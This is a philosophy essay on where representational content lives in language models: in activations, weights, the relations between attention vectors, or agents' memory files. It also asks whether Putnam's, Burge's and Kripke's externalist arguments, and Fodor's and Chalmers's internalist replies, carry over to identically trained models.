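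Researchers still can't count just any structure as a carrier. A sparse autoencoder finds directions that describe the activations compactly, but the procedure doesn't test whether the model's later layers respond to those directions. If they don't, the direction isn't a carrier the system can use, even if it sorts the inputs neatly. The bridge experiment is convincing because changing the activity changed what the model wrote.

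### Weights

Ava believes that Jospin is a Socialist even when she is asleep. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional and call a judgement she is making now occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent states in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights.

Kevin Meng and colleagues provided some evidence for this in 2022, when they altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Whatever they changed affected more than a single sentence, but less than a person's belief about the tower's location would.

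Whether weights carry content themselves, or only enable the network to produce activations that do, depends partly on how we use the word "carry". But an idle model has no activations, so anyone who says that it still represents the tower's location must attribute that content to its weights.

### Relations between activations

A vehicle can also be a relation between several activations. In *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026), Mallory argues that researchers should stop looking for a single vehicle of representation in a network. He compares a network to a natural language, in which words refer to objects, sentences have truth conditions, and other devices mark whether a speaker is asserting or asking. He thinks that directions carry content in transformers, and so do the distances between activations that the attention mechanism computes.

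Attention works through many small components called heads. From each token's vector, a head computes two further vectors, a query and a key. It then takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and the larger the result, the more the second token influences the first. Suppose a model reads "They discussed the loan beside the Rhine and then sat down on the bank". In a toy head with two dimensions, let the query of "bank" be (1, 2), the key of "Rhine" (1, 1) and the key of "loan" (2, −1). Then

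bank · Rhine = (1 × 1) + (2 × 1) = 3

bank · loan = (1 × 2) + (2 × −1) = 0

The head uses exponentials to convert these scores into shares. Since e³ is about 20.1 and e⁰ is 1, "Rhine" gets about 95% of the influence and "loan" about 5%, if we ignore the other tokens. (Real heads have many more dimensions and scale the scores first.) The dot product is closely related to distance, because the squared distance between a query q and a key k is |q|² + |k|² − 2(q · k). The query for "bank" is 1 away from the key for "Rhine" and about 3.2 away from the key for "loan".

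Rotating all three vectors by a quarter turn gives (−2, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 2). Five of the six numbers have changed, but the dot products are still 3 and 0, so the head gives "Rhine" and "loan" the same shares as before. Those shares depend on how the vectors lie relative to each other. This relation is a candidate for a vehicle, and someone who examined each vector separately would miss it. The calculation doesn't show the relation's content, which might be that the bank belongs to a river or only that the two words tend to occur together.

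Mallory adds that a relation between vehicles represents a relation between things only if some operation in the system uses it. An older design, the recurrent network, reads a text token by token and compresses everything it has read into a single vector. The same three vectors could occur in such a network at the same distances from each other, but no step would compare them, so on Mallory's view their distances would represent nothing.

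In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo apply a similar test to vehicles in general. The vehicle on a paper map consists of the printed shapes and colours, because readers respond to those and not to the type of paper. In a brain, the vehicle is probably something like the rate at which neurons fire.

Vehicles can also differ in format, meaning how they carry their contents. Some ways of numbering tokens are purely nominal. If "Rhine" is token 4,000 and "Rhône" is token 17,000, the gap between the numbers means nothing. In an analogue format, differences between vehicles mirror differences between the things they represent, so a little noise in the vehicle causes only a small error. Mallory calls a representation structural when the system also computes with those differences. Corey Maley, a philosopher who works on analogue computation, denies that analogue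 and structural representation are distinct. Mallory has conceded to him that two vehicles may share a content, so the mapping need not be one-to-one. But he keeps the distinction because a medium can vary in ways that no operation uses.

Formats matter because they make some computations easy and others hard. Female baboons keep track of which families outrank which, and of each animal's rank within her family. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo discuss Elisabeth Camp's suggestion that the animals do this with something like a tree diagram. Moving one baboon to a new place in the diagram changes her relations to all the others at once, while a list of sentences would need a separate correction for each relation that changed.

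The formats available to a language model may be limited. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that human language relies on formats more complex than linear ones, and that transformers support linear formats at best. He concludes that language models are models of the texts in their training data, and that we can learn little about human abilities from them. A model could still have several formats, as Mallory thinks, if they were all fairly simple.

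### Chips, copies and conversations

Suppose a company moves a language model to a different kind of chip. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo say that the vehicles in an electronic computer are ranges of voltage that stand for 1s and 0s, and that the exact voltage within a range makes no difference. By this criterion, the new chip contains new physical instances of the same kind of vehicle, just as a second printing of a map has new ink but the same lines. Different chips sometimes round numbers differently, which can change the last digits of the activations, but this matters only where it changes what later layers do. Those who accept integrated information theory will disagree, because they think the physical wiring matters too.

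The weights alone cannot carry everything a model represents. One set of weights may serve thousands of conversations at once. "Bank" might refer to the side of the Rhine in one conversation and a mortgage lender in another, and only the activations differ. The weights are a better candidate for carrying what a model represents in every conversation, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

David Chalmers has asked the related question of what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the options Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, and a thread that connects the computations in one conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread. *Are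 LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with a customer's Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though it runs on many machines around the world.

Congdon thinks this inquiry reaches a dead end, but the question of what has a state is at least separate from the question of what carries it. Ava has the belief about Jospin, and some pattern in her brain carries it. Similarly, a thread might have a state about the Rhine while a pattern of activations carries that state. Chalmers's answer therefore doesn't compete with the candidates above.

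### Moving a state from one model to another

Copies of one model have the same structures in the same places, but separately trained models do not. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* discusses two attention heads in the fourth layer of a small model, Pythia-14m, that seem to deal with noun phrases. If someone trained the model again from a different random start, there would be no reason to expect the heads with those numbers to do the same job, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Separately trained models can therefore share a kind of content-carrying structure only if the structures do the same job in each model.

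*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Fernando Cárdenas Piepereit, August 2026, revised November 2026) reports an experiment on whether a state from one model can have an effect in another. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a separate network to convert the activations that questions produced at a middle layer of Qwen2-0.5B, a small Alibaba model, into vectors of the kind that Microsoft's Phi-3-mini uses. He then compared each converted vector with Phi's own vectors for 20 questions that he had kept out of the training. The nearest Phi vector was for the same question in 45% of cases, against 5% by chance.

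He then gave Phi only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activations at the last token with a converted vector, and had the model generate up to 25 tokens. He computed Phi's own vector for the generated text. A trial succeeded if this text was nearer to the question he had given Qwen than to any of the other 19. As a control, he injected the converted vector for a different question and checked whether the text was still nearest to the original question.

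| From | To | Successes, right question injected | Successes, wrong question injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Each percentage comes from 30 trials, so the positive result is seven successes against none. After correction for the three comparisons, its p-value is 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The 30 trials used only ten questions, three times each, so they are not fully independent. This is weak evidence that the method works for one pair of models. It failed for both pairs with Mistral as the target, even though the conversion into Mistral's vectors was just as accurate.

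Even in the successful trials, Phi usually didn't answer the question. When the injected state came from "What is the square of 9?", Phi wrote about the area of a triangle. When it came from a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle, Phi wrote about how many legs animals have. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that he transferred a vehicle, meaning an activation pattern with a demonstrable effect on the output, and not a content. He had restricted his claim to this before he ran the test. A shift in topic doesn't show that the injected state refers to bicycles, or to anything else outside the two models.

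He is right to be cautious about content, but "transfer of a vehicle" is an odd description. The converting network computed a new pattern to fit a different space, so the pattern he put into Phi was not the one he took from Qwen. If anything survived the conversion, it was some information about the topic, much as a translator replaces every word of a sentence to keep its meaning. The wrong answers do not show that no content came across, since someone can think about bicycle wheels and still miscount them. Deciding whether the new pattern is about bicycles requires a theory of what gives a pattern its content, and the experiment was not designed to test one.

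### Agents and their notes

An AI agent is a program that uses one or more models to carry out a task, often with a memory and other software tools. One such agent might plan routes for barges. On Monday one of its models reads a notice on the web and writes "Lock at Iffezheim closed until Friday" in a file. On Tuesday another model reads the file and holds back a barge on the Rhine. On Monday night neither model is running, so there are no activations, and the weights contain nothing about the closure because training ended months earlier. Either the file carries the agent's information about the closure overnight, or the agent has no such information until the second model reads the file.

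Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a theory of content for such systems may have to be modular, so that each component can get its content from its own history and role. The models' activations and the note in the file might then have content for different reasons. The note, for instance, is in English and would mean something to a human reader even if no agent ever opened the file.

Vehicle externalists have a reason to count the file as part of the agent. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. They argued that the notebook holds some of his beliefs. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, sets out the four facts about Otto on which they relied:

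- He rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He accepts what he reads there automatically.
- He consciously accepted each entry at some time in the past, which is why it is there.

A file that an agent reads before every task could satisfy the first three conditions. The fourth is harder to judge because nobody knows whether a model consciously accepts anything. But Clark and Chalmers never claimed that all four were necessary, and they allowed that some cases may have no definite answer.

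Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two critics of this view, object that something can support a mental process without being part of it. The agent's power supply also affects what it does, but nobody thinks the power supply carries content. The file differs because its particular words determine which barge stays in port, which makes it a plausible vehicle for some content. This doesn't settle whether the file is part of the agent or only something the agent reads, and an agent has no physical boundary like a skull to suggest an answer.

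Even if the file is a carrier, content externalism doesn't follow. Suppose the file is part of the agent, and an exact duplicate of the agent, file included, sits beside an exactly similar river on another planet. A vehicle externalist can say that both notes have the same content, because everything that determines content lies within the enlarged agent. *Making AI Intelligible* calls this position "extended mind internalism". Content externalism doesn't entail vehicle externalism either. A state can be wholly inside a bare model and still depend on the river for its content, just as sunburn is wholly on the skin but counts as sunburn only because the sun caused it.

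Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a person's mind might, for some purposes, include the experts the person defers to and the chain of speakers from whom they got a word. Content externalists such as Putnam would then be internalists about this very large mind. But this preserves internalism only by moving the mind's boundary. To work out a model's contents, someone would still have to look beyond its weights and activations to other speakers and perhaps to the river.

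Clark and Chalmers called their view "active" externalism and the older view about content "passive", because Otto's notebook guides him now, while the events that gave his words their meaning may lie far in the past. Jutronić (2024), in *How is Content Externalism Characterized by Vehicle Externalists*, thinks this understates content externalism. Its defenders say that a causal link to horses is part of what it is for the word "horse" to mean what it does, not merely that horses once caused people to have the word. Similarly, having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold, whatever events produced the gold. She adds that a belief influences present behaviour because of its content, however old the origins of that content.

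Her first point is correct, but the second is harder to accept if, as Egan argues, a representation has its effects through its vehicle. If someone deletes the note on Monday night, the agent sends the barge on Tuesday. If the river and the word "Iffezheim" had a different history but the agent and its file were exactly the same, the agent would still hold the barge back, although according to content externalists the note might be about a different lock.

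## The case that content depends on the surroundings

The case for content externalism comes mainly from three arguments made in the 1970s about human speakers. Two concern what people's words refer to, and the third concerns what they believe.

### Water on Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) attacked two assumptions he found in most earlier theories. One is that knowing the meaning of a word is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. If both are right, two people in the same psychological state must use a word with the same extension. "Psychological state" here means a state that doesn't require anything besides the person to exist. Being jealous of a rival doesn't count, because it requires a rival.

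Putnam imagines Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people also speak English. The liquid in its rivers, lakes and rain looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is a different compound from H₂O, which he calls XYZ. In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar, an Englishman of that year, has a twin on the other planet who shares all his feelings and everything he would say to himself about "water". Putnam holds that Oscar's word still referred to H₂O and his twin's to XYZ, although scientists would have needed about another fifty years to discover this.

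To explain why the words differed before anyone could detect the difference, Putnam considers how people teach such a word. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", meaning that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as most of what people around here call "water". Discovering whether two samples are the same liquid may take a lot of science, so speakers can use the word for centuries without knowing what makes a sample water.

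In Putnam's Twin Earth argument, the speaker's internal state stays the same while the liquid around him varies, and the extension of "water" varies with it. In a second example, Putnam varies the other speakers instead. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of each is the same. Yet when he says "elm" he is talking about elms, because other people in his community can identify them. If people on Twin Earth had swapped the two words, his duplicate there would be talking about beeches when he said "elm". Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour, and compares it to the way someone who wears a gold ring relies on others to test the metal.

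### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's conclusion was about words, and he still described Oscar and his twin as having the same thoughts. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, gave an argument about thoughts themselves. It has three steps:

1. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis, for instance that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, he gives up this belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
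2. Imagine the same man with the same physical history from birth, the same pains and the same words heard at the same times, up to the moment he reports his fear. The only difference is that in this community, doctors and dictionaries apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has no other word that does. So he has no beliefs about arthritis at all, and his belief about his thigh is a different one, which may be true.

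The content of the man's beliefs changes even though everything else about him stays the same and only other people's use of a word varies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls this position social externalism, the view that the contents of beliefs and similar attitudes depend essentially on the norms of a person's social environment.

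The man in the first step accepts the doctor's correction because he was trying to talk about the same disease as everybody else. One could reply that he has a private concept that covers thighs as well as joints, but then he would have been right about his thigh, and the doctor's remark would have given him no reason to change his mind.

*Other Bodies* (Burge, 1982) applies the same conclusion to Twin Earth. Putnam had compared "water" with indexical words, such as "I" and "here", whose reference shifts with the context. On that comparison, Oscar and his twin could be applying one shared thought to different liquids, just as two people who think "I have a headache" could be having the same thought about different heads. Burge objects that "water" doesn't shift in this way. If Oscar flew to Twin Earth and, still speaking his own English, called the liquid in a stream "water", he would be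 mistaken, but he would be right if "water" meant the liquid called "water" around here.

*Other Bodies* adds two reasons to think the twin lacks the concept of water. He has never come across water or met anyone who has, so it's hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. And if his thoughts were about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as the belief that there is water in his glass, even though he formed them as sensibly as Oscar formed his.

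Putnam summed up his argument by saying that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misleading. On Burge's view, the twins' thoughts are in their heads, but they count as different thoughts partly because of what is outside their heads.

### Gödel, Feynman and chains of speakers

In *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, Kripke argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt had actually proved it, and Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. According to the description theory, these people are talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thinks they are clearly talking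 about Gödel and have a false belief about him. A speaker also doesn't need a description that fits only one person. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman and Murray Gell-Mann are famous physicists can still refer to each of them by name.

Kripke suggests that the names reach such speakers through a chain. Parents name a baby and talk about it to friends, and other people pick up the name from them. Someone at the far end of the chain refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him, even if they have forgotten where they got the name. What the speaker believes about the chain doesn't matter either. A man might have learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator, and later come to think he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator when he uses the name.

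This argument holds the speaker's beliefs fixed and varies the facts about who did what. We can easily construct a pair of internal duplicates from Kripke's account, though he doesn't describe one. Both know nothing about "Feynman" except that he is a famous physicist, but the chains of communication through which they got the name lead back to different men. The argument is about names, but it also has consequences for thoughts, since people can have a false belief about Gödel only if the belief is about him.

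### The common form

Let S be a system's internal state and C its content. If content internalism is true, the inside determines the content, so there is some function f such that

C = f(S).

A function gives only one output for each input, so S₁ = S₂ would imply C₁ = C₂. Putnam and Burge each describe two people for whom S₁ = S₂ but C₁ ≠ C₂, and the two Feynman speakers can be a third such pair. If any one of these descriptions is correct, C is not a function of S alone. Egan puts the point in terms of supervenience in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, where she reports Burge's conclusion that the content of beliefs does not supervene on the properties of the individual. Externalists replace the formula with

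C = g(S, E),

where E stands for the surroundings, including other speakers and the past.

A difference in reference is not always a difference in content. "The tallest building in town" picks out one building in Basel and another in Bern, but it has the same meaning in both. Internalists can therefore accept everything Putnam says about extensions and still maintain that Oscar and his twin share a narrow content, meaning content that is the same for all internal duplicates. Burge challenges them more directly than Putnam does, because he argues that the beliefs themselves differ.

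### Two models with the same weights

Human duplicates are awkward for Putnam's example because people consist largely of water. If the twin's body contains XYZ, he and Oscar cannot be physically identical. *Other Bodies* concedes this and suggests using a substance that people don't ingest, such as aluminium. A neural network avoids the problem, since its state can be specified entirely by numbers. (Anyone who insisted on physically identical computers would do better with water than with aluminium, which computers often contain.)

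Suppose that engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each collect everything that people on their planet had written by 1750. Because nobody knew the chemistry of either liquid, the two collections match letter for letter. The engineers then train the same program on them with the same random seed, the number that determines every random choice during training. If A is the program with its settings, r the seed and D the texts, training is a procedure T that produces the weights W:

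W = T(A, r, D).

Two runs can differ slightly in practice, because parallel processors may add numbers in different orders and so round differently. But the engineers can fix the order. Then A, r and D are the same on both planets, so the weights are identical to the last bit. Given the same prompt and random choices, every activation is identical too.

Suppose that both models print "There is something in water that burns". On the externalist view, "water" refers to H₂O in the first model's sentence and to XYZ in the second's. The sentence is true on Earth because water contains hydrogen. If XYZ has no ingredient that burns, the sentence is false on Twin Earth, even though the same computation produced it and an engineer could not discover the difference by comparing the two models' files.

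*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a similar case involving "pure thinker/talkers", which have no senses but can think and converse. A physically identical pair, one on each planet, would refer to different liquids because their language communities connect them to different liquids. The paper extends this to language models, provided they can refer at all.

The machine case rests on four premises. The first, and the only one purely about machines, is that identical inputs to the training procedure give identical weights. This follows because training is arithmetic, though a critic may doubt that two planets with different liquids would ever produce exactly the same texts.

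The second premise is that the human writers of 1750 already meant different things by "water". Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, defend this by appealing to the word's natural history, which on Earth involved H₂O. They add that the discovery that water was H₂O did not change the word's meaning. Searle rejected the premise, arguing that once we know the chemistry, we can choose either to reserve "water" for H₂O or to keep using it for anything with water's familiar properties.

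The third premise, that a model's word refers to whatever the people who wrote its training texts were referring to, is the most vulnerable of the four. Kripke requires anyone who receives a name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) relies on this requirement to argue that externalism does not by itself give a model's words a reference. If models need this intention and lack it, neither model's "water" inherits a reference, and the two models would neither be a counterexample to internalism nor support it.

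The last premise extends the argument from words to internal states. Burge could rely on the established practice of describing people's beliefs in the words of a shared language. There is no such practice for a vector in the middle layer of a network. Someone could accept that the printed word "water", as a word of English, refers to H₂O but deny that any activation does. Without a theory of which states have content and why, the example of the two models supports at most a conclusion about their words.

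### Which words the arguments cover

Putnam's argument works best for natural kinds, such as water or gold, whose samples share an underlying structure that speakers may not know. That structure does not always determine what the word applies to. *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science* (2024) discusses Putnam's own example of jade, a word people use for two different minerals that look much alike. Putnam accepts that if H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. He also allows that if the samples had shared no important structure, their familiar properties would have decided what counted as water.

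A different Twin Earth could be an exact copy of our planet, with real water. Its Rhine would still be another river. Engineers there could train their model on every text up to the present day, including chemistry books, and its weights would still match those of our model. Names therefore make a better machine case than water, because they require neither a strange liquid nor a cut-off date, and hardly anyone would say that our word "Rhine" refers to both rivers.

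Burge's argument needs a word that a person understands incompletely and is willing to be corrected about. The word doesn't have to name a natural kind, so if the argument works, it covers a great deal of vocabulary. Michael McKinsey questions whether the arthritis case shows that the contents of people's beliefs depend on their social and linguistic environment.

A machine version of Burge's case is also harder to build. His patient has never heard anything that reveals how other people use "arthritis", but a large language model has probably been trained on dictionaries that define it. If doctors on another planet also applied the word to ailments of the thigh, their textbooks would mention it, and a model trained on those textbooks would end up with different weights from one trained on ours. To keep the weights identical, engineers would have to train both models on a small collection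 of texts in which the difference never came up. When a model is trained on most of what its community has written, a difference in how that community uses a word will usually produce a difference inside the model.

Twin Earth cases are much harder to construct for logical and mathematical terms. People who understand "and" accept "A and B" when they accept both A and B, and the word refers to no hidden substance that could differ on another planet. Seven is the same number everywhere. Burge's argument can still apply when someone defers to others about what a word means. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians counted 1 as a prime number, and mathematicians today do not. Suppose two internally identical pupils, one from each period, have never thought about whether 1 is prime and would accept whatever their textbook said. They could mean different things by "prime". The community's usage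 has much less effect on what a pupil means if the pupil already knows the exact definition and reasons from it.

If an argument for externalism fails for a word such as "and", internalists still have to show how internal structure determines what that word means. Structure alone may not be enough, since the electronic gate described earlier computes AND under one labelling of its voltages and OR under another.

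### Whether the story guides the answer

These arguments depend heavily on people's intuitions about imaginary cases. According to *Computational Thought Experiments for a More Rigorous Philosophy and Science*, Twin Earth produces conflicting intuitions, one that Oscar and his twin share a concept because they are the same inside, and the other that they have different concepts because they are thinking about different substances. The paper also mentions rubies and sapphires, which are the same mineral, corundum, in different colours. People kept using two words after learning this, so underlying structure doesn't always decide how they classify things.

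*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that the Twin Earth story steers our intuition towards the externalist answer. It accepts that "water" differs in meaning between the two planets, but says that only readers who know the chemistry see two meanings, and that nobody on either planet could have noticed the difference in 1750. Putnam himself later became less strict about the case. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, he wrote that whether he would treat the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours depends on why he is translating it. He still thought that a dictionary writer should count the difference in extension as a difference in meaning.

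Externalists can reply that examples outside science fiction also support their view. In his 1975 paper, Putnam considers a piece of metal that Archimedes would have called gold because it passed every test available to him, though modern tests show that it isn't gold. If "gold" had meant whatever passed the tests of the day, Archimedes would have been right, and later chemists who disagreed would have been using the word differently, not correcting him. But if Archimedes had seen the results of further experiments, he would probably have agreed that he had made a mistake.

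Ordinary disagreement also suggests that content depends on the surroundings. In an example from a New Statesman article, a hairless cat runs past two people who disagree about whether cats can be hairless. One says "There goes a cat" and the other says "That's not a cat". If each person's beliefs determined what they meant by "cat", they would be talking about different things and could both be right, but in fact the second person is wrong.

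Externalists also need only one good pair of duplicates to refute the claim that C is a function of S. If intuitions about "water" are unstable, externalists can use the two Rhines instead. The objection is more serious for Burge's further conclusion about thoughts. The twins' words fairly clearly refer to different things, but it is much less clear that the twins have no thought in common when each is thirsty and reaches for a glass.

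### What the arguments leave open

*Making AI Intelligible* applies Kripke's picture to AI systems and holds that a symbol's role in a network's calculations does not determine what it refers to. If this means that the calculations alone are not enough, the arguments above support it. They don't show that the calculations are irrelevant. Putnam and Burge hold S fixed and vary E, which can only reveal whether E matters. Testing whether S matters requires holding E fixed and varying S. Suppose the texts and rivers on Earth stay the same, but engineers replace the trained weights with random ones. The model will print gibberish, and if "water" happens to occur in it, few people would think the model had referred to H₂O. The trained model's internal organization also makes it print "water" rather than "bread" when someone asks how to put out a fire.

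Not every connection with the world is enough, either. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that externalism can make reference look too simple, as if it were just a chain from a model's output back through the training data to a human use of the word and finally to an object. Kripke saw that many such chains don't preserve reference. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, the pet's name is causally connected to the emperor but doesn't refer to him. Children who talk about Santa Claus are probably not referring to the historical saint at the beginning of that chain. Kripke said that he was offering a better picture of reference, not a set of sufficient conditions. Part of that picture is the intention to keep the same reference, which already has content of its own.

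In Kripke's hardest case, a teacher tells a class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle. The teacher made this up and used the name that first came to mind, which happened to be a neighbour's. A causal chain connects the pupils' use of the name to the neighbour, but Kripke doubts that they now have a false belief about him. Language models produce many such cases. A model's training texts may mention hundreds of people called George Smith, and if the model invents a biography for "George Smith", causal chains lead back to all of them. Those chains don't settle whether the biography is a false account of one of them or is about nobody.

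## Whether internal structure can fix content by itself

People attribute contents to one another largely to explain behaviour. A man who believes it is raining takes an umbrella, even if what he heard was the neighbour's sprinkler, because his arm is moved by the state of his brain and not by the weather. If content is supposed to explain what he does, it seems it should depend only on what is inside him. This is the strongest motive for internalism. Oscar and his twin on Twin Earth both walk to the tap when they are thirsty, and it would be odd to explain their walks in two different ways because of a chemical difference that neither can detect.

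### Explaining behaviour from the inside

In *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980, reprinted in Haugeland's *Mind Design*), Fodor turned this motive into a rule for psychologists. He starts from the claim that mental processes are computations and so, like the programs Searle discusses, respond only to the shape of symbols, regardless of what the symbols refer to or whether they are true. Fodor calls this the formality condition. It leads to methodological solipsism, the strategy of classifying mental states as if nothing existed outside the person who has them.

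Fodor's example is a program by Terry Winograd that could make simple plans, apparently arrange blocks, and discuss what it was doing. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had set up the computer's memory as it would have been if they did. Fodor describes the program as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". All its beliefs were false, but this made no difference to how it worked.

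The strategy also fits how we explain people's behaviour. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. "He wants to marry his mother" is true if it only identifies whom he wants to marry, but anyone who used it to predict his behaviour would get it badly wrong, because he courts her on the basis of how he represents her.

None of this means that internal structure determines what a thought is about, and Fodor didn't think it did. He described a machine that answers baseball questions by printing, for instance, that Robin Roberts won 28 games. He said that the machine has not referred to Roberts. When Fodor himself thought about Roberts, he did refer to him, presumably because of how the two of them were causally placed in the world. But he doubted that there could be a science of such relations. Psychologists would have to wait for chemists to discover that salt is sodium chloride before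 they could say what people's thoughts about salt are about, and they would have to wait for some other science for everything else people think about. That may be a reason for psychologists not to study reference, but it is no reason to believe that content is internal.

A later argument of his, from 1987, aims directly at content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) gives it three premises:

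1. Mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content.
2. A thing's causal powers depend only on its intrinsic properties, those it has regardless of its surroundings.
3. Wide content is not intrinsic.

It follows that mental states must have some other content, which internal duplicates share. An example supports the second premise. An astronaut who lifts a weight on the Moon that someone else can't lift on Earth isn't necessarily stronger, because a fair comparison would put both of them in the same place. Burge replied that scientists often classify things by their normal surroundings. A heart and an organ that pumps waste might be similar enough for a surgeon to swap them, but biologists would still call only one of them a heart. Fodor weakened the second premise in 1991, and by 1994 he no longer thought narrow content was important for psychology.

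### The ant and its nest

Vosgerau (2018), in *Vehicles, Contents and Supervenience*, makes a similar argument from research on animals. A desert ant searches for food along a winding path and then walks straight back to its nest. If an experimenter picks it up before it heads home and puts it down elsewhere, it walks parallel to the correct route and ends up where the nest would be if it had been moved too. The ant can't be following signals from the nest, so researchers explain its route by saying that it represents where the nest is.

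If the same vehicle could have either of two contents, there would be two explanations of the ant's behaviour in terms of content but only one causal account of the vehicle. Vosgerau infers that the contents would have no causal role, which contradicts the assumption that they explain behaviour. He concludes that contents must supervene on vehicles, meaning that the same vehicle always has the same content.

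Vosgerau's principle doesn't by itself imply internalism. If the content of Oscar's thought differs from that of his twin's, the principle implies that the vehicles differ too. Since the two men are alike inside, the vehicles of their thoughts would have to extend into the world. The principle therefore rules out a combination that the comparison with sunburn allowed, in which contents are wide but vehicles lie wholly in the head.

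Externalists can reply that we often describe behaviour by its relation to the world. We say that Oscar drinks water while his twin drinks XYZ, and that the ant goes home, not just that it moves its legs. If behaviour described in this way is what needs explaining, the twins behave differently, and each twin's content can help explain what he does. Vosgerau answers that researchers count the displaced ant's walk as homing even though it never reaches the nest. If they didn't, they could learn nothing about how ants get home from their experiments with displaced ants.

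Vosgerau is right that homing behaviour doesn't have to end at the nest. But the displaced ant's walk counts as homing only because that route would normally have led to the nest. Described purely as a movement, it is a walk of a certain length in a certain direction, and it hasn't failed at anything. So describing the walk as homing depends on a relation between the ant and the world. Vosgerau accepts that, given the laws of nature, an ant can acquire a representation of its nest only by interacting with nests. He thinks the surroundings are irrelevant only to what an ant needs in order to use a representation it already has.

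The same choice of description arises for the two language models with identical weights, one trained on Earth and the other beside a duplicate Rhine. What the models share explains why both printed "Basel", but not why one of them is a good source of information about a river in Europe. Fodor would say that a theory of mental causes need not explain an action under every description. When Elizabeth Bennet is rude to Mr Darcy, she is insulting her future husband, but nobody expects a psychologist to explain why it was her future husband she insulted. This limits what psychologists must explain, but leaves open whether someone else must explain actions under the wider descriptions.

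### Narrow and wide content together

Philosophers disagree about whether there is any narrow content, meaning content that all internal duplicates share. Burge and others doubt that it is useful, while Gabriel Segal holds that ordinary content is already narrow. Segal points out that people used to reason about phlogiston just as they would have if it had been real, although there was no phlogiston to give the concept its content. So the concept of water may not get its content from water either. Externalists can answer that those chemists were still related to burning things and to other chemists, and that these relations may have helped give the concept its content.

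Many internalists take a middle position, on which a state can have both kinds of content. Chalmers (2002) gives a detailed version in *The Components of Content*. On his account, a thought's epistemic content specifies, for each possible world, whether the thought is true if that world turns out to be the actual one. Its subjunctive content specifies, for each possible world, whether the thought would have been true if things had gone that way, given how they actually are.

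Take the thought that each twin would express by saying "water is H₂O", perhaps as a guess:

| | World with H₂O in the lakes | World with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic content, Oscar | true | false |
| Epistemic content, twin | true | false |
| Subjunctive content, Oscar | true | true |
| Subjunctive content, twin | false | false |

If Oscar learned that his own lakes had always contained XYZ, he should conclude that water isn't H₂O, and so should his twin. The word "water" therefore has the same epistemic content for both. But Oscar's word refers to H₂O even when he imagines how things might have been, while his twin's refers to XYZ, so the word's subjunctive content differs between them. Epistemic content is narrow, and subjunctive content is often wide. The worlds used for epistemic content must also have a marked person and time, because otherwise nothing would determine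 which liquid was Oscar's in a world containing both planets.

Chalmers treats Burge's arthritis case in the same way. The patient and his duplicate each have a concept that picks out, roughly, whatever the people around him call "arthritis", but the people around the duplicate use the word for something else.

This answers a common complaint that narrow content can't be true or false. Epistemic content has truth conditions, though whether they hold depends on a particular world and a particular place in it. In his later paper on interpreting AI, Chalmers suggests that narrow content may often be enough for interpreting AI systems too. The two models beside their two rivers would share a narrow content, perhaps that the river called "Rhine" in their training texts flows through a city called "Basel".

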